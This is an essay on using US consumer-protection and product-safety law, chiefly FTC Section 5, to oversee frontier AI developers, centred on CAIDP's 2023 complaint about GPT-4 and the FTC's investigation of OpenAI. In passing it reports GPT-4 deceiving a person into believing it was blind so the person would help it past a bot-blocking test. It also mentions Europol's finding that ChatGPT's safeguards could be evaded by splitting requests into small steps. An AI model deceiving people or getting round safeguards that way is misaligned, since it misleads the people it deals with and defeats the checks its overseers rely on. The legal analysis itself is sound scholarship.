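# Consumer protection and product safety as oversight of frontier AI

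## What are consumer protection and product safety, and who speaks for consumers?

Consumer protection is the law and public enforcement that guard buyers and users against dishonest or harmful conduct by sellers. Product safety covers the rules and lawsuits about goods that injure people. Lawmakers and courts built both around cars, medicines, toys and household appliances. Since 2023, consumer groups and public enforcers have begun to use them against the companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in March 2023.

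People often confuse three separate bodies of law. Rules on unfair and deceptive practices govern how sellers behave. Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. Product-safety regulation sets the conditions for selling goods and lets an agency recall them. A lawnmower, for example, can be honestly advertised and legal to sell but still have a dangerous design.

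### Deceptive and unfair practices

In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), which makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Deception and unfairness have different tests, and a practice can meet one without meeting the other.

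The FTC (1983) set out a three-part test for deception in a policy statement to Congress. First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. If a carmaker advertises 60 miles to the gallon when its own tests show 45, the FTC need not find a driver whom the advert actually fooled. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably or, where the seller aims at a group such as children or doctors, an ordinary member of that group. An advert for Danish pastry is not deceptive just because someone believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Third, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do, as a claim about fuel consumption plainly is. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material.

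Vague boasting, which lawyers call puffery, generally does not count as deception because buyers do not take it seriously. This exemption is narrower than it sounds. The FTC refused it to a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". A false headline can also still be deceptive even if the small print corrects it.

Omissions are harder to challenge than false claims. An omission is deceptive when it makes something else misleading, but many omissions are lawful even when buyers would benefit from the information. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's consumer-protection bureau but was giving his own views, says that drivers need to know a car's full price but not how its engine works. He also describes an AI case very similar to the mileage example. The FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector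 of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate, while internal testing put it at 53.2% on non-academic writing. The deception test works best against companies that make checkable claims, because the FTC has much less to check when a developer promises nothing specific.

A business practice can be unfair even if the company says nothing false. In a December 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC said a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this definition into statute in 1994, as *Striking the Proper Balance* (2013) records. For example, buyers cannot reasonably avoid a danger that nobody has told them about. In one case in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, a company sold an exercise device called the Gut Buster without adequately disclosing, the complaint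 alleged, that its spring could snap during the recommended exercises.

Each part of the unfairness test has limits that matter for AI. The FTC excluded "trivial or merely speculative harms", but a footnote to the same letter says that a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, may count as substantial. The FTC also weighed harms against the burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. It added that it might not act where another agency has primary responsibility for safety. It had already rejected a petition for fuller disclosure about aerosol propellants because other scientific and legislative bodies were studying the safety of fluorocarbons. The concern was that these chemicals damaged the ozone layer, which would endanger everyone and not particularly the people who bought the cans.

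This weighing leaves the FTC room to change its mind. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool generated reviews. According to Mufarrige, the original complaint did not allege facts that made injury likely or account for the benefits of AI.

Before filing a lawsuit, the FTC can use a civil investigative demand to compel documents and testimony. It can then issue a complaint, hold a hearing and order a company to stop, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction, according to an outline from the New York Intellectual Property Law Association. Civil penalties mostly come later, for violating an existing order or a specific FTC rule. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce similar state laws and often sue alongside the FTC. Twenty-one of them and the District of Columbia joined the FTC's case against Uber in December 2025.

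### Defective products

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and it starts with an injury. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts recognise three kinds of defect, and a mower can have any of them:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. One mower leaves the factory with a cracked blade.
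- A design defect sits in every unit. The whole line lacks a guard that would have kept feet away from the blade at modest cost.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a danger that users would not otherwise see, such as a blade that spins on after the engine cuts out.

Most of the argument is about design. Many courts compare the mower with a reasonable alternative, weighing the foreseeable injuries the guard would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness. Some states consider instead, or also, whether the mower was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A maker is generally liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful. A passer-by hit by a stone from the mower can usually sue just as the owner can, so this branch of law also protects people who aren't customers. Successful plaintiffs normally receive money.

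### Standards and recalls

A product-safety regulator can act without waiting for someone to sue. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, can impose a mandatory standard when one is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury and the industry's voluntary standard would not adequately reduce that risk. It can also seek a recall when a defect creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. After more than 30 infant deaths and recalls of millions of drop-side cots, the CPSC adopted a standard that ended their sale from June 2011. An accredited laboratory must now test a cot design before the maker can sell it.

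In the European Union, national authorities enforce the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. They can order recalls, and they alert one another through a system called Safety Gate. They also enforce EU rules on unfair commercial practices, and the European Commission coordinates cross-border cases. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under a separate law, the EU AI Act.

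The laboratory test is an ex ante control, meaning it applies before the product reaches anyone. A lawsuit over an injury is an ex post control, but it can still make products safer in advance, because a mower company that expects to pay for severed toes has a reason to fit the guard. That reason weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Section 5 cases are also ex post, since the company has usually already acted, though the FTC can step in when injury is likely but hasn't yet happened. A recall falls between the two, because it comes after the first child is hurt but can still protect other children.

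### Consumer organisations and the developers' own promises

Consumer organisations are non-profits that test products, publish findings, or complain and sue on behalf of buyers and users. Consumer Reports, founded in the United States in 1936, is best known for its product tests and ratings. Public Citizen, which the campaigner Ralph Nader founded in 1971, lobbies and litigates in Washington. BEUC, in Brussels, is the umbrella group for national consumer organisations across Europe.

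Much of their interest in frontier AI concerns who checks the developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and promise not to release a model that could until safeguards are in place. These frameworks were voluntary at first. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, but the companies still largely choose the thresholds.

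The company also runs or commissions most of the tests, interprets the results, can rewrite the policy, and bears the cost of any product delay. Critics want someone without that stake to do the checking. *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), a complaint that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) sent to the FTC, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-4 without a prior independent assessment.

### A third player

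The obvious outsider is a government regulator, but it can come to favour the interests of the firms it oversees, which scholars call capture. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that capture is hard to prevent because the conditions that lead to it also lead to good regulation. Inspectors who deal with the same firm year after year can build enough trust to drop pointless rules in return for real improvements, but the firm can also win them over or bribe them. Rotating the inspectors protects against this but also destroys the trust.

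They use the political scientist John Scholz's example of a power plant that emits sulphur. Each cell shows the sulphur removed in a year and what the firm pays.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves money by evading whether the agency is strict or flexible, and the agency removes more sulphur by being strict whether or not the firm evades. A single encounter therefore ends with 75 tons removed at a cost to the firm of $3 million, which is worse for both than removing 100 tons for $2 million. Over repeated encounters, they can reach the better result if the agency responds to evasion with strictness and returns to flexibility once the firm complies.

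Capture undermines that threat. Ayres and Braithwaite represent it as a weight, α, that the agency places on the firm's payoff, leaving 1 − α for the public's. Suppose 25 tons of sulphur count for as much as $1 million, so each side's outcomes run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Against an evading firm, strictness scores 2 for both sides. Flexibility scores 1 for the public and 4 for the firm, so a captured agency values it at 1 + 3α. Once α exceeds one third, the agency prefers to let the firm evade. Some sympathy for the firm is useful because it stops an agency from adding demands after the firm has cooperated, but a firm that can buy more sympathy than that will usually want to.

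Their remedy is tripartism, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a full participant. The group and all its members get access to all the information the regulator has. The group also takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute, so it can act when the regulator will not. In their simplest example, workplace safety, an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, receives the report, and can bring an enforcement action if the inspector lets a dangerous machine run.

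A firm that wants to escape punishment now has to win over the agency and every group with standing. If each costs the same to capture, adding four groups makes capture five times as expensive, while the profit from evasion stays the same. Some activists cannot be bought, and Ayres and Braithwaite give Nader as the example. A group that does sell out risks losing its members to a rival.

The possibility that a consumer group will join can be enough to restrain the other parties. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991), the article on which the book chapter is based, describes how the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations handled industry standards in the early 1980s. The federation could afford to sit on only about 50 committees at a time. For some of the others, it declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still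 join.

In the model, a group that cannot tell whether a firm is behaving does best to attack it every time. Ayres and Braithwaite use this to answer the worry that campaigners are zealots who would wreck any sensible bargain, arguing that shutting campaigners out helps to make them zealots. The evidence for this is thin. They cite a study by Scholz of 34 US states in which labour involvement went with less effective safety enforcement, and reply that the study measured involvement by complaints filed, which weak enforcement could itself have caused. The reply is fair but leaves their own claim untested, and they call their case "purely theoretical". The essay *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

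Money is the more practical difficulty. When US agencies tried drafting rules jointly with the affected parties, the process burdened smaller groups with few resources the most. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no power base and no information base, and they would have the state pay for technical experts.

They also designed it for carrying out laws that a legislature has already settled. Many of the most important commitments about frontier AI are in documents the developers wrote themselves, and the statutes consumer bodies know best concern sales, injuries and household goods. Only the FTC can bring a case under Section 5, so a group that wants a case brought has to persuade the FTC. Consumer bodies can still fill the third player's role for frontier AI only if they can learn what the enforcer knows about a model, have a say when the enforcer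 and developer settle terms, and act on their own when the enforcer does nothing.

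## What did the 2023 complaint ask the FTC to do about GPT-4, and what came of it?

CAIDP's 46-page complaint to the FTC was an early test of that role. CAIDP filed it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. CAIDP is a policy research group that trains people in AI policy, compares national AI policies and advises governments, with a network of experts in 60 countries. It does not test products as Consumer Reports does, and it has no mass membership of buyers, so its evidence against GPT-4 came from OpenAI's documents, press reports and other people's research.

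### What CAIDP wanted

Ten days earlier, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP had announced the plan in an open letter. They asked the FTC to "hit the pause button" and warned of catastrophic outcomes if people could not keep control of these systems. The letter is on CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023), the group's web page about the case. The complaint itself made more specific requests. CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, to find that the commercial release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, and to take these steps:

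- halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI
- require an independent assessment of GPT products before any future deployment
- require OpenAI to comply with the FTC's guidance on AI before deploying GPT further
- require independent assessment throughout the life of the product
- set up a public system for reporting GPT-4 incidents, like the FTC's system for reporting fraud
- start a rulemaking on baseline standards for generative AI products

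The word "further" matters because GPT-4 was already on sale. CAIDP included OpenAI's price list to show that it was a product in commerce. None of the requests would clearly have made OpenAI withdraw GPT-4 from existing customers, and CAIDP did not ask for the model to be deleted or for anyone to be refunded. The FTC had already ordered smaller companies to delete models or algorithms. In 2021 it made the developer of a photo app delete the models it had built, and in 2022 it made another company destroy children's data and any algorithms derived from it.

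CAIDP's wording varied, though. Its summary referred to "further commercial releases of GPT-4", its list of requests referred to "further commercial deployment of GPT", and the headline of its press release called for suspending further sales. A ban on further sales could have shut new customers out of GPT-4 itself. The law firm O'Melveny read the request in roughly this broad sense, telling clients in *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) that CAIDP wanted to halt GPT-4's commercial deployment. The open letter suggests a narrower reading, because it asked for a moratorium on "further commercial versions of GPT".

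On either reading, OpenAI could have kept training more powerful models and using them internally. The day before CAIDP filed, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Rotenberg signed it. CAIDP described the letter as a call to suspend deployment and said that this was "precisely the focus" of its complaint, but the letter asked for a pause in training, not in sales.

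### OpenAI's own document as evidence

Much of the complaint relied on the GPT-4 System Card, in which OpenAI described the risks it had found in the model and what it had done to reduce them. CAIDP quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning associations about marginalised groups and its finding that the model still made up facts, often more convincingly than earlier versions. OpenAI had also called its safeguards "limited" and "brittle".

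On cyberattacks, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 continued a trend of potentially lowering the cost of some steps in an attack, that it was useful for drafting phishing emails, and that it might speed up tasks such as combing through stolen data. It also said GPT-4 could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities "without safety mitigations", but the version on sale had mitigations. For evidence of actual misuse, CAIDP cited outside sources. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that people could get past ChatGPT's safeguards by splitting a request into small steps. Check Point, a security company, reported that criminals with little or no coding experience were already using ChatGPT to write malicious software, but it published that finding two months before GPT-4 came out.

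CAIDP linked GPT-4 to weapons only in the complaint's opening paragraph, where one sentence listed "Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons" among dangers that OpenAI had acknowledged. CAIDP never explained what GPT-4 could contribute to a weapon, who might be hurt or how likely that was, though this was arguably the gravest risk in the complaint.

Relying on the System Card also had a legal drawback, because a company that publishes its product's dangers can better defend itself against the charge that it hid them. The System Card is more useful for showing unfairness, since someone who loses money to a GPT-written phishing email could not have avoided the loss by reading about the risk on OpenAI's website. CAIDP stressed that OpenAI had released GPT-4 "with full knowledge of these risks", but the tests for deception and unfairness depend mainly on what consumers are likely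 to believe or suffer, more than on what the company knew. Complaints like this one may also give developers a reason to publish less, and CAIDP was already objecting that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's size, training data or training methods.

CAIDP then devoted 14 paragraphs to people who wanted AI slowed down or more tightly controlled. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that a process allowing slower releases would be highly desirable, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, had said that regulators should be involved. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the Canadian MP Michelle Rempel Garner compared AI with new medicines, which go through small trials before large ones. These quotations show that credible people were worried, but not that OpenAI had misled or injured a consumer.

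A more useful passage elsewhere in the complaint describes how OpenAI asked expert forecasters how its choices about the release would affect the risk of "acceleration", meaning a race between companies that lowers safety standards. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would reduce that risk. OpenAI therefore knew of a less risky option. An FTC case on this basis would be difficult because such a race endangers people in general, and no particular customer could point to an injury from it.

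One of the people CAIDP cited cast doubt on treating GPT-4 as a consumer product. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic, wrote that people should think of GPT-4 as closer to a large oil refinery than to typical subscription software. The people most at risk from a refinery are often its neighbours, who may not be its customers.

### Which grounds fit Section 5

CAIDP quoted the tests for deception and unfairness but did not apply them to each ground separately. The table does that, using the evidence in the complaint.

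| Ground | Main evidence | Closest legal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | OpenAI's admission about demeaning associations | Unfairness, but no example of someone losing a loan, a job or anything else |
| Children's safety | A senator's account of tests on My AI, Snapchat's chatbot | Unfairness, but the tests were of another company's product |
| Consumer protection | Questions from BEUC about bad financial advice and biased credit scoring | Neither yet, because these were possible future uses |
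| Cybersecurity | The System Card, Europol and Check Point | Unfairness, though criminals would do the direct harm |
| Deception | False answers and doubtful test scores | Deception for the scores, much less clearly for the answers |
| Privacy | Users seeing other people's chat histories | Unfairness, or deception if OpenAI had promised better security |
| Transparency | Undisclosed training data and methods | Usually neither, unless the silence made another claim misleading |
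| Public safety | Unexpected model behaviour and the race between companies | Neither, on evidence this general |

Privacy was the best ground for an unfairness case because OpenAI had already shown some users other users' chat histories and had to suspend the chat history feature. CAIDP gave the incident one paragraph and wrote more about whether OpenAI complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU law that the FTC does not enforce.

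The best deception argument was also brief, taking up only one of the 18 paragraphs that CAIDP wrote under that heading. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had warned that OpenAI might have tested GPT-4 on material already in its training data. If so, the model's published results on professional exams could have exaggerated its ability. This resembles the Workado case, in which the company advertised an accuracy figure that its product allegedly could not match in other uses.

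The complaint's cybersecurity claim needed a way to hold OpenAI responsible for what criminals did with GPT-4. CAIDP did not use the FTC's "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company can be liable for supplying others with the tools for unlawful conduct. A few months later, the law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested in *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* that the FTC might extend the theory to a tool that made data breaches easy for many people. Even with that theory, CAIDP would have had to weigh the harm against GPT-4's benefits, which its legal analysis did not do.

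On public safety, CAIDP conceded that existential risk "falls outside the realm of the FTC's legal authority". It may have conceded too much, because under the FTC's own letter on unfairness, a significant risk of concrete harm can count as substantial injury, and the test doesn't exclude harms for being too large. But CAIDP lacked evidence that GPT-4 made an existential disaster likely.

### Is a false answer a deceptive practice?

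CAIDP wrote that people usually call GPT-4's errors "hallucinations" or "misinformation", but that the FTC should understand them as deception. It cited a 2021 paper from the AI company DeepMind that proposed using "deception" for cases in which a model's prediction causes a user to believe something false.

This is fairly close to the legal standard for deception. A company can commit a deceptive practice without intending to mislead anyone, so a language model's lack of a motive to lie does not matter. An authoritative tone could also lead a reasonable person to believe a wrong answer, and a wrong answer about medicine or money may well affect what the person does.

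But the seller itself has to do the misleading. When GPT-4 invents a court case, OpenAI has sold a product that works badly, but it has not obviously told the user that the case exists. If every such error counted as OpenAI's own false statement, the FTC could in principle treat each wrong answer as a violation, including answers about politics or history that have nothing to do with selling GPT-4. OpenAI had also warned on its blog that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and CAIDP quoted the warning. A warning does not always cure a misleading impression, but it makes the impression harder to prove.

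The complaint also blurs the distinction between deception in the ordinary sense and deception of consumers. It includes an episode in which GPT-4 convinced a person that it was blind so that the person would help it pass a test meant to block bots. The episode is alarming for other reasons, but OpenAI was not selling anything to that person. CAIDP would have had a stronger case based on what OpenAI told customers about reliability. If a company advertises that its model's answers are dependable and its own tests show otherwise, the false answers become evidence against the advertisement.

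### International principles as "established public policies"

Congress lets the FTC consider "established public policies" as evidence in an unfairness case. CAIDP argued that two sets of international principles qualify. One is the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The United States endorsed these principles, which include the principle that AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks in normal use or foreseeable misuse.

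The other is the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which their drafters presented in 2018 at an international conference of privacy commissioners. The Guidelines are closer to what CAIDP wanted, because they call for adequately evaluating a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and require institutions to shut a system down if human control is no longer possible. CAIDP cited endorsements from more than 300 experts and 70 organisations, but none from the US government, so it is doubtful that the Guidelines represent established American policy.

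Even if both documents qualify, the statute says that such policies "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. CAIDP quoted that sentence in a footnote, but wrote in its main text that the FTC "is expected to consider" these policies, where the statute says that it "may". The OECD principles can therefore strengthen a case only if it already shows a likely injury.

This was a serious problem because CAIDP objected mainly that nobody independent had assessed GPT-4 before its release, and the lack of an independent assessment does not in itself injure consumers. CAIDP could have argued, but did not, that the missing assessment made a particular injury more likely, for instance by showing that outside testers would have caught the fault that exposed people's chats.

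The FTC's own guidance could not fill the gap either. In 2020 and 2021 the agency had published advice on AI, including a suggestion that companies consider publishing independent audits. CAIDP first called these points "recommended best practices", then summarised them as what companies "must" do. The law firm Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) describes such guidance as non-binding.

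### The FTC's demand to OpenAI

Authorities elsewhere reacted faster than the FTC. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns the day after CAIDP filed. BEUC, whose warnings CAIDP had quoted, then called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots, according to CAIDP. BEUC worried that the EU AI Act would take years to apply. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, said chatbots might deceive and manipulate people and that public authorities needed to reassert control over them.

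At an open FTC meeting on 18 May, CAIDP fellow Christabel Randolph told the commissioners that CAIDP had not received an acknowledgement of its complaint. She asked whether they had opened an investigation and, if not, why not. On 10 July, CAIDP filed a supplement about newly discovered problems, including risks to democracy, and about investigations and legal proceedings in nine other countries. CAIDP said in it that the FTC still had not acknowledged the original complaint.

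Three days later the Washington Post published a leaked, partly redacted copy of a civil investigative demand from the FTC to OpenAI. The FTC had sent the 20-page document that week, according to Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). It contained 49 inquiries and requests for 17 classes of documents, by Mintz's count. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy or data security, or to "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm".

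Many of the questions concerned ordinary consumer protection. The FTC asked where OpenAI got its training data, how it removed personal information from it, and what it had done about the leak of chat histories. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* reports that the agency also asked for all advertisements and public statements about the accuracy or capabilities of OpenAI's products, along with any research on how well consumers understood them. With those documents, the FTC could compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew.

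The FTC's demand also covered some of the more dangerous capabilities. It asked about complaints that OpenAI's models had caused any of the "safety challenges" in the System Card, which, as ArentFox Schiff point out, included weapons proliferation and cybersecurity. The FTC thus took its list of risks from the System Card, as CAIDP had done in its complaint. But the question covered only harm that somebody had noticed and reported, so OpenAI could have answered it fully without saying how close GPT-4 came to helping anyone build a weapon.

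The FTC put new emphasis on reputational harm, asking how OpenAI dealt with false or disparaging statements about real people. In June 2023 a Georgia radio host had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement. The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023) suggests that the FTC could use reputational harm as grounds for acting against false model output. But FTC cases of this kind are rare. The precedent Mintz cites is a 2002 case in which the drug company Eli Lilly allegedly disclosed the email addresses of more than 600 people who used Prozac. That case concerned the disclosure of true, private information, so it offers little help with invented accusations.

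The demand also drew a political objection. In September 2023 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, that the agency was exceeding its powers and moving towards policing protected speech. He compared its approach to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the do-not-call list (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). His objection has some force against questions about bias and disinformation, where the FTC might end up judging what a model may say, but much less against questions about a data leak or an advertisement.

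Cruz also asked what evidence the FTC had, before it sent its demand, that OpenAI had violated Section 5. By his own account of the statute, the FTC needed only reason to believe that OpenAI held evidence relevant to a violation. Because this threshold is lower, a complaint with weak legal arguments can still be a reasonable basis for an investigation.

### Did the complaint lead to the investigation?

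CAIDP presented the investigation as a result of its work. It announced on its web page that the FTC had acted "Following CAIDP Complaint", and wrote that the demand "closely traces" the issues it had raised. CAIDP and the FTC did both ask about privacy, safety and misleading claims, and both relied on the System Card.

That overlap could easily have arisen without the complaint. The System Card was public, the leak of chat histories had been in the news, and the FTC had been warning companies about exaggerated AI claims since before GPT-4 came out. Khan had written in the *New York Times* in May that the government must regulate AI. Several class actions had accused OpenAI of privacy and intellectual-property violations in the month before the demand, according to Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*. The demand also dealt at length with false statements about individuals,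 which CAIDP had not made a separate ground of its complaint.

The July supplement is unlikely to have prompted the FTC's demand. CAIDP filed it on a Monday, and the demand was public by Thursday, which left very little time to draft 49 detailed inquiries. The March complaint may have contributed, since it gave FTC staff organised evidence more than three months earlier. Only the FTC's internal records could show whether staff used it.

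In November 2023, CAIDP sent the FTC a 37-page second supplement that described enforcement abroad, new problems with ChatGPT and commitments that CAIDP said OpenAI had not kept. In a letter to Khan, it quoted President Biden's new executive order on AI, in which he promised to enforce existing consumer-protection law. This time CAIDP wanted the FTC to finish the investigation and issue an order establishing safeguards.

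No such order, lawsuit or public closing letter appears to have followed. In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, partly for failing to meet "established public policy standards" (EPIC, 2024). When the FTC opened a broader investigation of AI companies in 2026, The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* mentioned the 2023 inquiry but gave no outcome.

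The silence is hard to interpret because many FTC investigations end without enforcement, and the agency publishes closing letters only some of the time, according to ArentFox Schiff. The staff may have found no violation, or the inquiry may have stalled. CAIDP got the investigation it had asked for, but it learned of this from a newspaper leak and could not make the FTC reach a decision.

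## Can a safety promise be a deceptive claim?

Holding a company to its own statements is easier than treating its model's false answers as deception, as CAIDP did with OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers make many statements about safety in their frameworks, system cards and marketing. The FTC could challenge a misleading statement before any model had hurt anyone, if the statement mattered to customers' choices.

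The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over a safety framework. The closest precedents concern smaller companies that allegedly exaggerated what their AI products could do.

### Evolv, DoNotPay and Workado

Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered weapons scanners, and schools make up half its business. The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops, and outperform metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv later added a setting to catch more knives but said the scanners would still miss some.

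Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about weapons detection, test results or any other important aspect of a product's performance without "competent and reliable evidence". That means objective work by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Evolv paid no money, but it had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), then an FTC commissioner, opposed the cancellations but supported the complaint, partly because it protected the children whose safety depends on the scanners. Those children were not Evolv's customers, so a case about deceived buyers can sometimes protect other people too.

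DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had neither tested whether the service matched a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check the quality of its work. The FTC could therefore challenge the claim without proving how good the service was. The final order of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

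Workado claimed a precise accuracy figure for its detector of AI-written text. But customers submitted marketing copy, and the underlying model could reliably classify only academic writing, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). Mufarrige attributes the finding of much lower accuracy on other writing to internal testing, while the FTC attributed it to independent testing when it announced the settlement. Workado needed evidence for its claim either way. The order will normally last 20 years and requires no payment, but Workado must describe its evidence on the relevant web page within one day of making any new claim about how well a detector works.

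System cards contain many figures like Workado's. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards block 98% of requests for help with biological weapons. If it tested them only on direct questions in English, and real attackers split their requests into innocent-looking steps, the figure could mislead in the same way.

These three orders appear to remain in force. The Rytr order, which the FTC set aside, was different because the FTC never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its writing tool could do. The FTC relied on the "means and instrumentalities" theory and on a claim that the tool unfairly produced numerous reviews without regard for accuracy. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that a supplier can be responsible for someone else's deception in at least three situations: when it provided deceptive marketing material, sold an inherently deceptive product, or had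 reason to know that a customer would use the product to violate Section 5. The complaint against Rytr described none of these and did not allege that anyone had used the tool to create and publish a false review.

The commissioners cited DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement they would continue. The law firm Skadden, in *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls this a dual approach, with less enforcement over what AI products can do and continued enforcement over false claims about them. The continued enforcement covers false safety promises.

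In 2026, Air AI agreed to a ban on marketing business opportunities to settle FTC charges that it had misled small businesses about how much they would earn with its services. Its $18 million judgment was reduced to a $50,000 payment because the company and its operators could not afford more, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026).

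In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders for Cox Media Group and two other marketing firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold advertising that supposedly used AI to listen to conversations through people's devices. The FTC alleged that they were actually reselling email lists (National Law Review, *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay*, 2026). The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox misleading sales material. Frontier developers often sell through cloud companies, so a developer that gave its resellers a false safety claim might be liable on the same basis.

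The payments in these cases would be trivial for a frontier developer. The order would matter more, because each violation of it can cost up to $53,088.

### Testing one promise

Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework: "We will not release a model that passes more than half of our hacking tests unless we monitor every conversation for attempted attacks." It then releases a coding model that passed 62% of the tests but monitors only one conversation in ten. Nobody has used the model in an attack yet.

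This promise is a factual claim even though it concerns the future. The developer named a test, a score and a safeguard, so anyone with its records could tell whether it had kept its word. The FTC lists failure to perform promised services among the practices it has found deceptive. The developer may have been sincere when it published the promise. But if the promise is still on its website after it releases the model, customers can reasonably take the promise to describe what they are buying. They will think the model either scored no more than half or comes with full monitoring, and neither is true.

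Here the developer's own records contradict the claim. The developer would also have a problem if, like DoNotPay, it had never run the tests, or if, like Workado, it had run tests that did not resemble how customers use the model. But if it monitored every conversation and still missed an attack, its promise would be true, because it promised only to look for attacks. Evolv had allegedly promised to find every weapon, which is a much harder promise to keep.

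The developer might reply that an appendix defines "monitor" as checking a sample. When a claim has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one. A definition in an appendix may not help if most readers never read it. But this could depend on the audience. A bank's security team would probably read the appendix, but someone who saw the promise in an advertisement would not.

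Materiality is the hardest part to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because, as it quotes the Supreme Court, companies generally promote what they believe consumers are interested in. That reasoning suits an advertisement better than a long policy document. The FTC also presumes that safety claims are material, but that presumption fits poorly here because this promise mostly protects strangers whose computers someone might attack. A subscriber who wants help with a spreadsheet may not care, though a hospital choosing a coding tool probably would, especially if its staff had asked about misuse. The FTC could prove materiality with a survey, customer testimony, or evidence that people pay more for a monitored product.

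The FTC would therefore have a good case if the developer had used the promise to win the hospital's business, but a doubtful one if the promise appeared only in the framework. Even if the FTC won, the order might do little to prevent hacking. An order like Workado's would stop the developer from making the claim without evidence, so the developer could comply by deleting the promise and continuing to monitor one conversation in ten.

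### Promises to policymakers, forecasts and withdrawn pledges

Developers write safety frameworks largely for governments and researchers. A false promise that persuades a senator to support a weaker law could do a lot of damage, but the senator isn't acting as a consumer. The FTC would need to show that the promise also reached customers, perhaps with the marketing material it demanded from AI companies in 2026. States that accuse OpenAI of deception under their own consumer laws may face a similar problem.

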